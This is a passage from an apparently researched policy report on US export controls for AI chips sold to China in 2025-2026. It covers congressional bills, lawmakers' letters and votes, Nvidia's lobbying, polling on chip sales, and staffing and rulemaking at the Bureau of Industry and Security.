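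The MATCH Act was the most ambitious of the bills. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, wrote it to bring allied countries' controls on chip-making equipment into line with American ones and to prohibit sales of the most essential machines to China. Mast argued that without those machines, China could not make its own advanced chips for years. If he is right, the bill matters more in the long run than limits on any one Nvidia product, but it would need cooperation from the governments whose companies sell the equipment.

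Several other measures dealt with the agency itself:

- McCaul's bill would write a presumption of denial into law for sensitive technology, according to Representative Michael McCaul's *McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup* (2026). BIS had dropped that presumption for qualifying H200 sales three months earlier. His bill would also reform the technical advisory committees, which BIS had left dormant.
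- The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay whistleblowers who report violations to BIS, as the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage of Export Control Legislation* describes.
- The Export Controls Enforcement Act aims to strengthen enforcement at BIS. Its leaders were two Democrats, Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, and two Republicans, Huizenga and Jefferson Shreve (Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove's *Kamlager-Dove, Huizenga, Meeks, Shreve Celebrate Committee Passage of Bipartisan Bill* (2026)).

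A separate House bill, H.R. 8289, responds to exporters' complaints about delay. Congress Docket says it would require a licensing decision within 90 days, and a written status update by day 120 if no decision had been made. Licensing officers with expertise in the technology would have to review every application. BIS would have to report each quarter on applications that had waited 90 days or more and give the reasons. GAO would audit the process. BIS would still need enough qualified officers to meet the deadlines.

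Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026) predicted objections from the White House and industry, which had already raised concerns about new limits on chip-making tools. On the day of the committee's votes, Lutnick told a Senate subcommittee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China.

### Who signed letters with whom

Letters from members of Congress have no legal force, and signing one takes little effort, but they are useful evidence because members choose what to say and whom to say it with. In February 2025 Warren and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wrote a joint letter asking the administration to fix the weaknesses in export controls that the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek had exposed.

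After the H20 reversal in July, members of the two parties sent separate letters. On 18 July John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, told Lutnick that the April ban had been the right decision and asked how Commerce would keep the chips from China's military (Export Compliance Daily, *More Lawmakers Scrutinize Move to Allow H20 Chip Sales to China*, 2025). On 28 July five senior Senate Democrats, including Schumer, Warren and Mark Warner of Virginia, wrote to Lutnick expressing "grave concern" (Senator Mark Warner, *Top Senate Democrats Sound Alarm on Administration's Decision*, 2025). The House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025) said they no longer had confidence that the administration was following the interagency review that the 2018 law calls for.

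In August, after the 15 percent deal, Moolenaar warned against a precedent that "incentivizes the Government to grant licenses", and six Senate Democrats wrote to Trump about the legal and security risks.

Moolenaar then proposed allowing some sales under a "rolling technical threshold", described in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI* (2025). Chinese companies could buy chips slightly better than the best that China can make in quantity, and total Chinese AI computing power could not exceed 10 percent of the American total. The proposal accepts the administration's argument about dependence but limits sales. The H200 would probably not qualify, since it was well ahead of anything Chinese companies made.

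On 12 December 2025, four days after Trump's H200 announcement, Lutnick again received letters from both parties. The seven Democratic senators raised "the appearance of corruption", citing Huang's personal lobbying and a donation for the White House ballroom, and asked whether Commerce would license H200s for DeepSeek. Moolenaar stressed how far Huawei lagged behind. That lag weakens the case for selling, because Nvidia has less need to defend the Chinese market against a weak competitor. He also credited Commerce with "commendable action" against Huawei's suppliers (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2025).

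Moolenaar's letters show that some Republicans also criticised the sales, although the signatures alone suggest that Democrats opposed them and Republicans backed them. Republican critics probably had trouble signing letters that accused the President of selling favours, and Democrats had little reason to leave the accusation out.

Banks and Warren wrote to Lutnick on 23 March 2026, days after the Super Micro indictment (Senate Banking Committee (2026)). They asked Commerce to pause and review every active licence for advanced Nvidia chips bound for China or for intermediaries in Southeast Asia. They wanted BIS to renew no licence until it had checked buyers in person and Nvidia had strengthened its compliance. They also asked Commerce to determine whether Nvidia's leaders had made false statements about diversion, citing Huang's remark in May 2025 that there was "no evidence" of it.

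The letter blames Nvidia and the smugglers, not Trump, which is probably why Banks could sign it. But its demand for a pause on all licences for China was tougher than anything in the Democrats' December letter, which consisted mostly of questions. Commerce had granted the first H200 licence in February, so a pause would have halted the President's policy. The pause could have lasted a long time, because checking buyers in person requires Beijing's cooperation.

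### Republicans after the H200 decision

What members said, signed and voted for did not always match:

| Republican | Said | Signed or sponsored | Voted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brian Mast | Advised against H200 sales | AI OVERWATCH Act | For his bill, against calling H200 sales a danger |
| Jim Banks | His bill reinforces Trump's policy | GAIN AI Act, AI OVERWATCH Act, letter seeking a pause in licences | No separate Senate vote on either bill |
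| John Moolenaar | Opposed H20 sales, then proposed a sliding limit | His own letters, AI OVERWATCH Act | For the Remote Access Security Act |
| Michael McCaul | Called for stronger controls | Bill for a presumption of denial | For the Remote Access Security Act |
| Darrell Issa | Congress should not act as regulator | Bill to assess the effects of chip controls | For remote access controls, "present" on AI OVERWATCH |
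| Andy Barr | Gave no explanation | | For remote access controls, against AI OVERWATCH |
| Rich McCormick | Gave no explanation | | For remote access controls, against AI OVERWATCH |

Outright reversals are hard to find. McCaul, who complained under Biden that BIS approved too many sales, proposed tighter licensing under Trump. Mast and Huizenga kept pushing bills that Sacks or the industry disliked. Moolenaar softened his position before the H200 decision, and in January he cosponsored Mast's bill.

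Banks changed his position more. In 2025 he led a bill that the White House was lobbying to kill. By July 2026 he was presenting the AI OVERWATCH Act as a way to "reinforce President Trump's policy" and write the conditions of the H200 rule into law. The act would still bind a future president, or Trump himself if he decided to sell Blackwell chips. At least in the bill, Banks had accepted H200 sales under conditions, although his letter four months earlier had asked to suspend them.

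Barr and McCormick are the clearest examples of Republicans who favoured controls in general but voted against one that constrained Trump. Barr had warned about Chinese investment in 2018 and voted for remote access controls in January 2026, so his no vote doesn't show that he wanted more chips to go to China.

Issa and the Arizona Democrat Greg Stanton introduced a bill that would require federal agencies to assess whether the chip controls on China work. The committee passed it unanimously, but a vote for a study does not show whether a member supports the controls.

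### Why the bills stalled

Republican sponsors in 2026 presented their chip bills as support for the AI Action Plan or for the President's own restrictions, much as Cotton had presented his Huawei bill in 2019. This won votes in committee, but it also affected what the bills covered. None of the main ones would ban H200 sales, which had prompted much of the activity in Congress. The reluctance to oppose Trump is clearer from what the bills omit than from how members voted on them.

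White House opposition probably determined what happened to the GAIN AI Act. It explains less about the later bills, since officials helped draft two of them and, by mid-July 2026, the administration had taken no public position on the three proposed for the 2027 defence bill. Lobbyists were active on both sides. Before the January vote, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours tighter controls, gave Republicans on the committee a fact sheet answering the bill's critics (Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026)). Huizenga alleged that some of those critics were "literally being paid" for their opinions.

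Party leaders also decide which bills get a vote by the full chamber. The Remote Access Security Act got one in the House because Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise helped schedule it, and its sponsor, Mike Lawler of New York, thanked them. The bill did not require the administration to do anything. The AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts would all have required Commerce to take or stop some action, and none of the three had gone beyond committee in the House by mid-July.

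Their supporters therefore turned again to the defence bill, which Congress passes every year. *Tech* (Banks, 2026), a news report that Senator Jim Banks republished on 15 July, said the manager's amendment to the Senate's 2027 bill would include all three. It described this as a sign of broad support among senior senators, despite significant opposition in the tech industry. The Remote Access Security Act was not among them. The Chinese embassy in Washington said the measures would disrupt global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

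This time Democrats caused the delay by voting on 14 July against opening debate on the Senate bill, because they objected to the war with Iran and to the bill's cost. Some of them were among the strongest supporters of chip controls, which the bill was meant to include. The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July by 219 to 206, largely along party lines, according to MeriTalk. When Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the two chambers' bills in mid-October, in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, they had to use the version the Senate committee had approved in June by 18 votes to 9.

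The chip provisions moved again only after a scandal forced out Nvidia's chief executive in November. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three chip bills, including the 18-month ban on Blackwell sales, to the final defence bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting). House and Senate leaders had already agreed, so the bills needed only Scott's approval. Congress had not yet voted on the final text.

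## Who wanted to sell chips to China, who did not, and what voters thought

Neither party had one position on selling AI chips to China. Some Republicans favoured sales, including White House officials who accepted Nvidia's case and others who mainly wanted a trade settlement with Beijing. Republican opponents included committee chairmen worried about China's military and populists who distrusted big technology companies. Almost all Democrats in Congress opposed the sales, but many Democratic voters were becoming less keen to confront China.

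### Nvidia's case for selling

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the export controls "a failure" in Taipei in May 2025. He said Chinese companies were already talented and the controls had given them "the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to develop faster. *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips* (Dyos, 2025) also quotes him saying that China has half of the world's AI researchers and that if they run short of Nvidia chips, "they will use their own". Huang wanted them to build on American technology instead.

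He also said Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95 percent when Joe Biden took office to 50 percent by May 2025. In October he said the share was zero and that he couldn't imagine any policymaker thinking that was a good idea, according to Fortune (2025).

David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, sided with Nvidia against the chip bills in Congress. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly defended H20 sales as a way to get Chinese developers hooked on American technology. His defence rested partly on the H20 being only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in December 2025 that the company couldn't "degrade" its chips for China because Chinese buyers wouldn't accept them, "so we should offer the most competitive chips we can" (Associated Press, carried by Broadband Breakfast as *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans*,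 2025).

If Huang is right, selling China old chips creates little dependence, and the policy works only if the United States sells it chips close to its best. Trump ruled that out when he excluded the Blackwell chips.

Supporters of sales also argue that Chinese revenue pays for American research and jobs, and Trump mentioned jobs in his H200 announcement. For Nvidia, the research argument is unconvincing in late 2026, when the company is setting revenue records with almost no data-centre sales to Chinese customers.

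### A settlement with Beijing

Some officials cared more about what Beijing would give in return for the chips than about how China would use them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had described the H20 ban as a negotiating chip. These officials' best argument is that Washington needs something to trade for Chinese rare earths.

Officials who see export controls as leverage in negotiations are unreliable allies for Nvidia, because they may want to tighten the controls before a summit and loosen them afterwards.

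Trump fits this group better than any other. He has imposed very high tariffs on China and threatened more, but the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* (2026) describes him as more open to deals with Xi Jinping than the China hawks in his own base are. This may be the simplest explanation of why his chip policy changed so often.

### Republicans against the sales

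Michael Kratsios, Trump's White House science adviser, also called for "strict and simple" controls and for rules that would make sellers check who their customers are. He told a technology conference in April 2025 that peace with China "depends on keeping America's bleeding-edge technology out of our competitor's hands", according to Fortune (2025).

Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee on China, made a similar argument in Congress. They reason that computing power helps China's military as well as its companies, so selling China more of it narrows the American lead. They were reluctant to criticise Trump by name. Williams (2026) reported in *Republicans Break With Trump Over Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* that they openly disagreed with him over his support for Huang in December 2026, after Huang had testified behind closed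 doors for nearly 12 hours.

Populist Republicans took the same position for different reasons. American Compass, a conservative think tank that distrusts free trade and large corporations, wants a complete ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. It argues that China lets American companies in, takes their technology and then pushes them out, as it did with solar panels. In its view, Nvidia is either naive about China or doesn't care. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana skipped Huang's meeting with Republican senators in December 2025. He joked that Huang was richer than the Holy Trinity and said he didn't blame him for wanting more, but wouldn't go to him for objective advice.

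Jim Banks, the sponsor of the GAIN AI Act, argued for the bill on Steve Bannon's podcast, which has a populist audience, shortly before the Senate passed it. Other populists opposed such bills. Laura Loomer, the activist who had urged Trump to remove National Security Council staff in 2025, attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act as "pro-China sabotage disguised as oversight". As in 2025, she seems to have been concerned mainly with loyalty to Trump.

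Some Republican senators fell between these groups and were willing to hear Nvidia out. Mike Rounds of South Dakota called the December meeting "very healthy". He said Nvidia would love to compete in China again some day but understood that export controls mattered for national security.

### Democrats

Elizabeth Warren raised concerns about both security and corruption. She wrote to Huang that AI chips exported to China "are also being used for military purposes". She also said that Chinese companies were getting advanced chips through subsidiaries in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to TNW's *Jensen Huang won’t testify before the Senate on Nvidia’s China chip sales*. On corruption, she argued that Huang's private access to Trump and Republican senators was shaping the policy.

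Christopher Coons, a Delaware Democrat, argued against the sales on security grounds without alleging corruption. "I want free markets and free societies, democracies to have the upper hand," he told CNBC. He also disputed the claim that the H20 was too weak to matter, calling it "far from crappy", as quoted in Stocktwits' *Senator Christopher Coons Prefers Democracies To Have Access*.

Few Democrats have expressed doubts about broad controls in votes on chips. In January 2026 no House Democrat voted against the Remote Access Security Act, although 65 had voted against creating the Select Committee on China three years earlier. The closest thing to an argument for those doubts came from Third Way, a centre-left think tank. Its memo *Americans Want to Outperform China, Not Fight It* (Sagatelova and Guha, 2026) says voters see China as "a competitor to be beaten, not an enemy to be vanquished"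 and want cooperation where interests align, provided the United States prevails on its core interests. The memo argues against a new cold war, but someone could agree with all of it and still oppose selling H200 chips to China.

### Dependence or denial

Supporters of sales argue that Chinese developers will stay dependent on Nvidia if they can buy its chips, while supporters of controls argue that denying China the chips keeps it behind. Huang's market-share figures are the best-known evidence against controls, but they are not conclusive.

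Huang gave percentages, but only the number of chips sold can show whether the controls worked. Suppose Nvidia sells 95 chips in China and Chinese makers sell 5. If the controls cut Nvidia's sales to 5 and Chinese makers still sell 5, Nvidia's share drops to 50 percent and China's total falls from 100 chips to 10, which would be a success for the controls. If Nvidia keeps selling 95 while Chinese makers grow to 95, its share also drops to 50 percent, but China's total rises to 190 and the controls would have failed.

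The later fall from 50 percent to zero supports his case even less, because by October Beijing's resistance to the H20 was keeping Nvidia out of China at least as much as the controls were.

China also gets more restricted chips than the export controls allow on paper. In November 2026 the Washington Post found traders at Shenzhen's Huaqiangbei electronics market offering Nvidia chips that the Commerce Department bars from China. The market is a few miles from the villa where Trump had met Xi the week before, according to the extract in Political Wire's *Top Nvidia Chips Are Still Being Sold in China* (2026). Such open sales mean that sellers don't much fear getting caught, at least on the Chinese side. China may still not have all the chips it wants, because training a large model takes thousands of chips wired together, and market traders don't usually offer that.

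The Shenzhen trade also casts some doubt on Huang's warning. Fewer people would smuggle American chips if Chinese ones were good enough to replace Nvidia's. Some Chinese buyers evidently still prefer Nvidia after four years of controls, so the habit of using its chips has lasted longer than he implied.

Renting chips abroad weakens US efforts to deny China computing power, but it also keeps Chinese engineers writing software for Nvidia's platform, which is what supporters of H200 sales say they want. The administration evidently thought the practice large enough to need a rule in November 2026.

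Legal H200 sales in 2026 were too small to provide much evidence for either side's theory, because the Chinese government restricted them. In describing the case for a ban, American Compass had written that China "would never let an American company control the Chinese market anyway", and Beijing has so far behaved as that argument predicts. The evidence for the denial argument is somewhat stronger, because continuing demand for banned chips suggests a real shortage, but smuggling and rental mean that the controls deny China less than intended.

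### Huang's access to Trump

In early April 2025 Huang attended a $1 million-a-seat dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. The White House then dropped its planned curbs on the H20, according to Michigan Public's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia H20 chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (2025). Fortune reported that the change came after Huang promised new investment in American AI data centres, which Nvidia announced on 14 April as a $500 billion plan.

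The government imposed the H20 licence requirement on 9 April, the day Michigan Public published its story, so any reprieve won by the dinner or the promise was very short. These events are weak evidence that Huang could simply buy a policy.

Huang met Trump on 3 December 2025 to discuss export controls, and five days later Trump allowed H200 sales to China. The timing suggests that Huang may have influenced the decision but doesn't prove it, because Trump had other reasons too, including his talks with Xi. Still, few executives can make their case to a president days before a decision worth billions to their company. Huang also sits on Trump's council of science and technology advisers, according to TNW.

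Democratic senators had a harder time reaching Huang. Warren invited him to testify at a public Banking Committee hearing on AI on 11 June 2026. As the committee's senior minority member, she could not compel him to attend. He declined and offered committee members a tour of Nvidia's headquarters in California. The next month he had a private dinner with Republican senators. In the press release *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO's Private Dinner with Republican Senators* (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), Warren asked whether he had been lobbying them to kill the bipartisan chip bills, and noted that he had also found time for the Mar-a-Lago dinner and a trip to meet Xi.

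Nvidia's public position was milder than its lobbying. Huang said in December 2025 that he supported export controls and that American companies should have "the best and the most and first", but Nvidia opposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made that a legal requirement. Huang also objected to the AI OVERWATCH Act because, he said, the Commerce Department already enforces export controls and "one source in the government to enforce laws I think is plenty". Darrell Issa made a similar argument when he declined to support the bill in committee.

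### The campaign against the AI OVERWATCH Act

On 15 January 2026, the day after Trump formally approved the H200 sales, about a dozen conservative accounts on X began attacking the AI OVERWATCH Act, which had received little attention since December. Some had more than a million followers. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, published two days later, compared the posts. Eight used a phrase about winning or losing the "AI race", and seven said that the bill would strip Trump of power. Two contained the words "Democrats and their Deep State partners". Two also had the same typo, a lowercase L in place of the capital I in "AI", which two people are unlikely to make independently.

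Several of the accounts had documented or apparent ties to earlier campaigns by Influenceable, a company that pays conservatives to post. One campaign, against limits on buying soda with food benefits, reportedly paid $1,000 or more per post. Model Republic said it did not know whether Influenceable had organised the posts about the chip bill, and neither Influenceable nor Nvidia replied to its questions. Loomer, whose post was among them, has strongly denied taking money for posts. The matching errors are good evidence that some of the text had a common source, but not of what that source was or whether anyone was paid.

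The posts were also wrong about the bill. Several said Democrats were behind it, though Mast wrote it and every cosponsor at that point was a Republican. The conservative Daily Caller News Foundation also pointed this out. Loomer warned that a Democratic House could "greenlight" chip sales to China, although the bill would let Congress block sales. Sacks endorsed one of the posts with the word "Correct".

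The campaign did have a serious argument, which one of the smaller accounts made briefly, that Trump needs leverage over China and loses some of it if Congress can block his deals. But the committee approved the bill almost unanimously six days after the campaign began.

### Whether "doomers" captured China policy

Nvidia and its allies often blamed the chip bills on "doomers", a dismissive name for people who think advanced AI could kill or disempower humanity. Many of the groups that work on this risk grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money or time. Nvidia and its allies claimed that a small network of people frightened of AI in general had persuaded Washington to treat chips as a China problem.

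The charge has some basis. Many AI safety advocates favour chip controls, partly because chips are easier to count and track than software, so limiting them is one of the few practical ways for governments to slow or monitor AI development. Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbied House Republicans for the AI OVERWATCH Act, and the AI Policy Institute, another group concerned with AI risk, commissioned polls showing support for it. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has argued publicly for tight controls, and Loomer named him as a backer of the bill. Anthropic was founded around AI safety, but it also competes with Chinese developers who would use the chips, so it has both safety and commercial reasons to support controls.

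The bill's other supporters had little to do with fears of AI catastrophe. They included Microsoft, American Compass and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish foreign policy think tank. Microsoft would gain if Chinese customers couldn't compete with it for Nvidia's chips. Oren Cass, American Compass's chief economist, called the bill "how America First policy looks". The first Trump administration had restricted Huawei's access to chips in 2019 and 2020, before the current alarm about AI had much influence in Washington.

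The record since January 2025 is also hard to reconcile with the claim that these groups run the policy. The administration loosened several controls, when the groups wanted the opposite. They promoted chip bills, but none of the main ones had become law by early December 2026.

### What voters thought

The most useful polls come from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a research organisation, because it asked about the same policy three years running, a ban on American companies selling sensitive high-tech products to China. The Council's *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition* (2025) surveyed 2,148 adults in July 2025, and its later report surveyed 1,025 in March 2026. Overall support for the ban was 68 percent in the first survey and 69 percent in the second, but the parties diverged.

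| Share who support the ban | 2024 | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | About 83% | 83% | 87% |
| Independents | 75% | 65% | 65% |
| Democrats | 78% | 56% | 61% |

The 22-point drop among Democrats is far too big to be sampling error. The five-point recovery may be sampling error, since the 2026 sample had only a few hundred Democrats. A majority of Democrats still supported the ban in every year.

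The phrase "sensitive high-tech products" is vague, and the word "sensitive" invites agreement. American Compass (2026) asked specifically about AI chips in a YouGov survey of 1,000 registered voters in early May 2026. The survey gave respondents arguments on both sides, then offered a middle option of selling China chips a year or two behind the best, which is roughly the H200 policy.

| | Sell the most advanced chips | Sell only less advanced chips | Sell none |
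|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9% | 33% | 58% |
| Republicans | 4% | 29% | 67% |
| Independents | 10% | 35% | 55% |
| Democrats | 12% | 38% | 50% |

American Compass wants a total ban, and the question told respondents that the United States is "far ahead" of China in these chips, which may have made selling look unnecessary. In a June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), more people in both parties thought China was ahead on AI development than thought the United States was. Only 17 percent of Republicans and 9 percent of Democrats said the United States was ahead. AI development is not the same as chips, but many respondents to the chip question were probably judging the sales on a premise they would not have chosen themselves.

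American Compass asked people who opposed at least some sales why they did. Among those who wanted a total ban, 44 percent chose the argument that AI is dangerous, especially in the hands of an authoritarian government, and 17 percent chose the argument about winning a race. The first option combines fear of AI with fear of the Chinese Communist Party, so choosing it doesn't show that a voter expects AI to cause a catastrophe, but worry about dangerous technology clearly extends beyond a few activists.

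The AI Policy Institute found similar support for the bills themselves. In its online survey of 1,023 likely voters on 18 June 2026, 66 percent favoured the AI OVERWATCH Act and 13 percent opposed it, according to the institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026). Support was 72 percent among Republicans and 63 percent among Democrats. The MATCH Act, which covers allies' chip-making equipment, had the support of 77 percent of Republicans and 59 percent of Democrats. The survey question, published in the institute's *Toplines AIPI National Export Controls* (2026), described the MATCH Act in a sentence about preventing sales to China and gave no argument against it. Few voters will have heard of the bill, so they were mostly reacting to that sentence.

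Poll results on restricting China's access to technology depend on how the question is worded. Verasight's *China tech-access restrictions leave many Americans undecided* reports an April 2025 survey of 1,000 adults. It asked whether they approved of foreign policies that restrict China's access to critical technologies such as AI, and let them answer neither. Forty percent approved, 17 percent disapproved and 44 percent chose the neutral answer. The two-thirds majorities in other polls therefore probably include many people with no firm opinion.

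Voters also wanted things that conflict. In the American Compass poll, 66 percent said Trump should seek a deal with Xi to increase economic cooperation, and 12 percent preferred a hard line. Among respondents classed as strong China hawks, who opposed both Chinese investment and unrestricted chip sales, 55 percent still wanted the deal. Trump and his critics in Congress can therefore claim public support with equal justification.

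### Whether voters or leaders moved first

Americans' views of China generally softened over this period, mostly among Democrats. *Americans’ views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* (Silver and Clancy, 2026) draws on two Pew surveys, of 8,512 adults in January 2026 and 3,507 in March. The share of Democrats who called China an enemy fell from 28 percent in 2024 to 22 percent in 2025 and 14 percent in January 2026. Among Republicans it fell from 59 to 45 percent between 2024 and 2025, then hardly moved. The Star's *Rise in Republicans wary of China as bipartisan agreement lessens* (2026) reports that the gap between the parties in the Chicago Council's rating of feelings toward China was 16 points, the widest in 50 years.

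Democratic leaders have not followed their voters on chips. Voters' support for a technology ban had already dropped by late July 2025, when senior Senate Democrats were protesting against the H20 reversal. If voters had been following those senators, support should have risen. The Chicago Council suggests that Democrats were reacting to Trump, his tariffs and the higher prices that came with them. Frances Lee found that congressional leaders react similarly to a president of the other party. Democratic voters seem to have associated Trump with confronting China, even while he was relaxing the chip controls.

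Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips to China between mid-2025 and early 2026, and Republican support for a ban on technology sales to China was, if anything, slightly higher afterwards. Both MAGA supporters and other Republicans favoured a ban. That should have made it safe for Republican members of Congress to oppose the sales, but 71 percent of Republicans in Pew's March survey also trusted Trump to make good decisions on China, down from 78 percent the previous August. Voters would have agreed with a member who opposed the chip sales but disapproved of an attack on Trump.

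Views may depend on age. Among Republicans, 32 percent of those under 50 called China an enemy, compared with 55 percent of those 50 and older. In the American Compass poll, 39 percent of Generation Z wanted a total chip ban, compared with 69 percent of baby boomers, though the Generation Z figure comes from only 122 people.

Few voters paid attention to Nvidia for most of the period. In April 2026, 45 percent of 2,000 adults said they weren't familiar with Jensen Huang, according to Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Jensen Huang is*. That changed in November, when he resigned after media reports of an affair with a woman accused of spying for China. He returned two weeks later at Trump's urging. In mid-November, 54 percent of Americans thought the affair had compromised national security and 17 percent thought it hadn't, according to YouGov's *54% of Americans think Jensen Huang’s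 affair with Alice Huang has compromised* (2026).

Trump's part in bringing Jensen Huang back was unpopular, though the margin depends on the question. YouGov's *Americans are about twice as likely to say reinstating Jensen Huang was* (2026) found that 19 percent approved of Trump's involvement and 60 percent disapproved. Rasmussen Reports' *Nvidia Scandal*, a survey of 1,121 likely voters taken at almost the same time, found that 32 percent thought the administration was justified in pushing for Huang's return and 48 percent thought it wasn't.

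## Further departures and stalled rules, December 2025 to October 2026

While Congress worked on chip bills in 2026, BIS lost more experienced officials and published few new rules. The departures don't explain most of the stalled work. The two biggest projects, a worldwide permit rule and a list of more than 100 risky companies, were well advanced when work on them stopped.

### Kurland, Cannon and the import office

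Kevin Kurland left BIS in December 2025 after 28 years and several senior posts. Freifeld and Shepardson (2026), in *Trump administration pushes out official whose unit banned Chinese vehicles, sources say*, listed his exit with the earlier ones of Dan Clutch, from the Office of Export Enforcement, and Matthew Borman, who had joined the law firm Akin Gump. They gave no reason for Kurland's departure. Borman, Eileen Albanese and Kurland each had more than two decades of service, and the bureau lost all three in under a year.

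Elizabeth Cannon's departure in January 2026 looks more like a removal. She resigned, but two sources told Freifeld and Shepardson that the administration would otherwise have reassigned her and planned to put a political appointee in her job. *Another Misstep in U.S.-China Tech Security Policy* (Sherman, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the administration had pushed out two officials from her office.

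Cannon ran the Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services, the part of BIS that screens foreign technology coming into the United States. Its authority comes from an executive order that Trump signed in May 2019. The office can block technology from companies under the control or jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary" (China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela) if the technology poses an undue risk of sabotage or another unacceptable risk to national security. It can act against one company's goods or a whole class of products, such as all Chinese-made routers. By early 2026 it had used this power twice, to ban the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky in 2024 and to keep nearly all Chinese passenger cars off the American market in 2025.

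None of this stops Nvidia chips from leaving the country, so the office's losses bear only indirectly on chip controls. Cannon did have relevant experience, having supervised and prosecuted export control cases at the Justice Department, including the 2017 case against ZTE. But her office's recent record is more useful as a comparison. On 9 January the Commerce Department withdrew a plan to restrict Chinese drones that it had sent to the White House months earlier, and a rule on Chinese trucks was on hold. Freifeld and Shepardson reported that Commerce had paused actions restricting both imports from China and exports to it after the trade truce. If work stopped on both sides of the bureau at the same time, the truce is a better explanation than the loss of chip experts.

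A BIS spokesperson said the staffing changes would strengthen the office. Sherman, a technology policy researcher, wrote that the administration had "gutted" it. "Gutted" is a strong word for two departures from an office with about a hundred funded positions, though the abandoned drone rule partly supports it.

In November, some former Commerce officials described Lutnick's time as secretary in terms of "chaos" and "micromanaging", according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department* (2026). The Nvidia scandal had already put Lutnick under pressure by then, but the complaint about micromanaging matches what people had told Bloomberg in April about Kessler's reviews of individual licences.

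### The worldwide permit rule

The Commerce Department had promised in May 2025 to replace the AI Diffusion Rule with something simpler. In late February 2026 it sent other departments a draft called "AI Action Plan Implementation", and withdrew it on 13 March.

The draft would have required US approval for AI chip exports to any country, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Reuters' *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* gives the main terms, from a document its reporters saw. Foreign companies that wanted up to 100,000 chips would have needed their government to give assurances to the US government. For 200,000 or more, the drafters were considering requiring the foreign country to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees.

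The draft went further in one respect than the Biden rule, which the administration had called burdensome, because the Biden rule let 18 close partners buy without a licence. The larger difference was that a country's access to more chips would depend on the size of the order and what the buyer's government offered in return, rather than mainly on which group BIS had put the country in. The administration had already made deals of this kind with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both of which agreed to invest in the United States. On 5 March Commerce confirmed that officials were discussing how to formalise that approach.

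Government assurances could help prevent diversion, since they give Washington someone to hold responsible. Investment in American data centres would not, because a country could pay for a large one in Texas and still let chips at home reach a Chinese company.

After the withdrawal, a US official said the "supposed rule was always a draft and remains a draft." A former official told Reuters that the administration was probably divided over how to lead the world in AI while protecting national security. The public record supports this inference. The AI Action Plan called for exporting American AI hardware to willing allies, and a permit for every large order would have slowed those exports. David Sacks had opposed several chip bills in Congress, while the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wanted strict controls.

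Staff losses may have delayed the draft, as the former BIS official Meghan Harris had predicted in early 2025, but they don't explain why it failed, because it had already reached the stage where other departments comment. BIS published the narrower rule on remote access eight months later.

### The Entity List stops growing

On 8 October 2025 BIS added 26 organisations and three addresses to the Entity List for helping to supply Iran with aircraft parts, drone components and electronics. Nineteen of the 29 entries were in China, nine in Turkey and one in the United Arab Emirates, according to International Trade Insights (2025). BIS published no further additions in the rest of 2025 or the first half of 2026.

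| Period | Entries added |
|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2022 | 463 |
| Fiscal year 2023 | 465 |
| March to December 2025 | 143 |
| January to June 2026 | 0 |

The first two figures come from BIS's annual reports, which Senator Elizabeth Warren cited in a July 2026 letter. The other two come from Miller & Chevalier. The 143 entries were made up of 82 in March, 32 in September and 29 in October. The 2022 and 2023 totals are a high baseline because BIS was then also listing companies that supplied Russia's war in Ukraine.

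The length of the gap shows the slowdown more clearly than the totals do. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher, 2026) reports that BIS made additions every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024. At that pace, it would have published about seven rounds between 8 October and 26 June, the date of the count.

A list that doesn't grow also gets weaker, because companies on it can change their names or buy through new intermediaries. Koren and Spicher give the example of Tenco Technology, which BIS listed in 2019 for trying to get American electronics for Iranian weapons. It then took new names that seemed unrelated, and BIS had to amend the entry in 2022 and 2024. The suspended Affiliates Rule would have helped with subsidiaries, but not with a company that renames itself.

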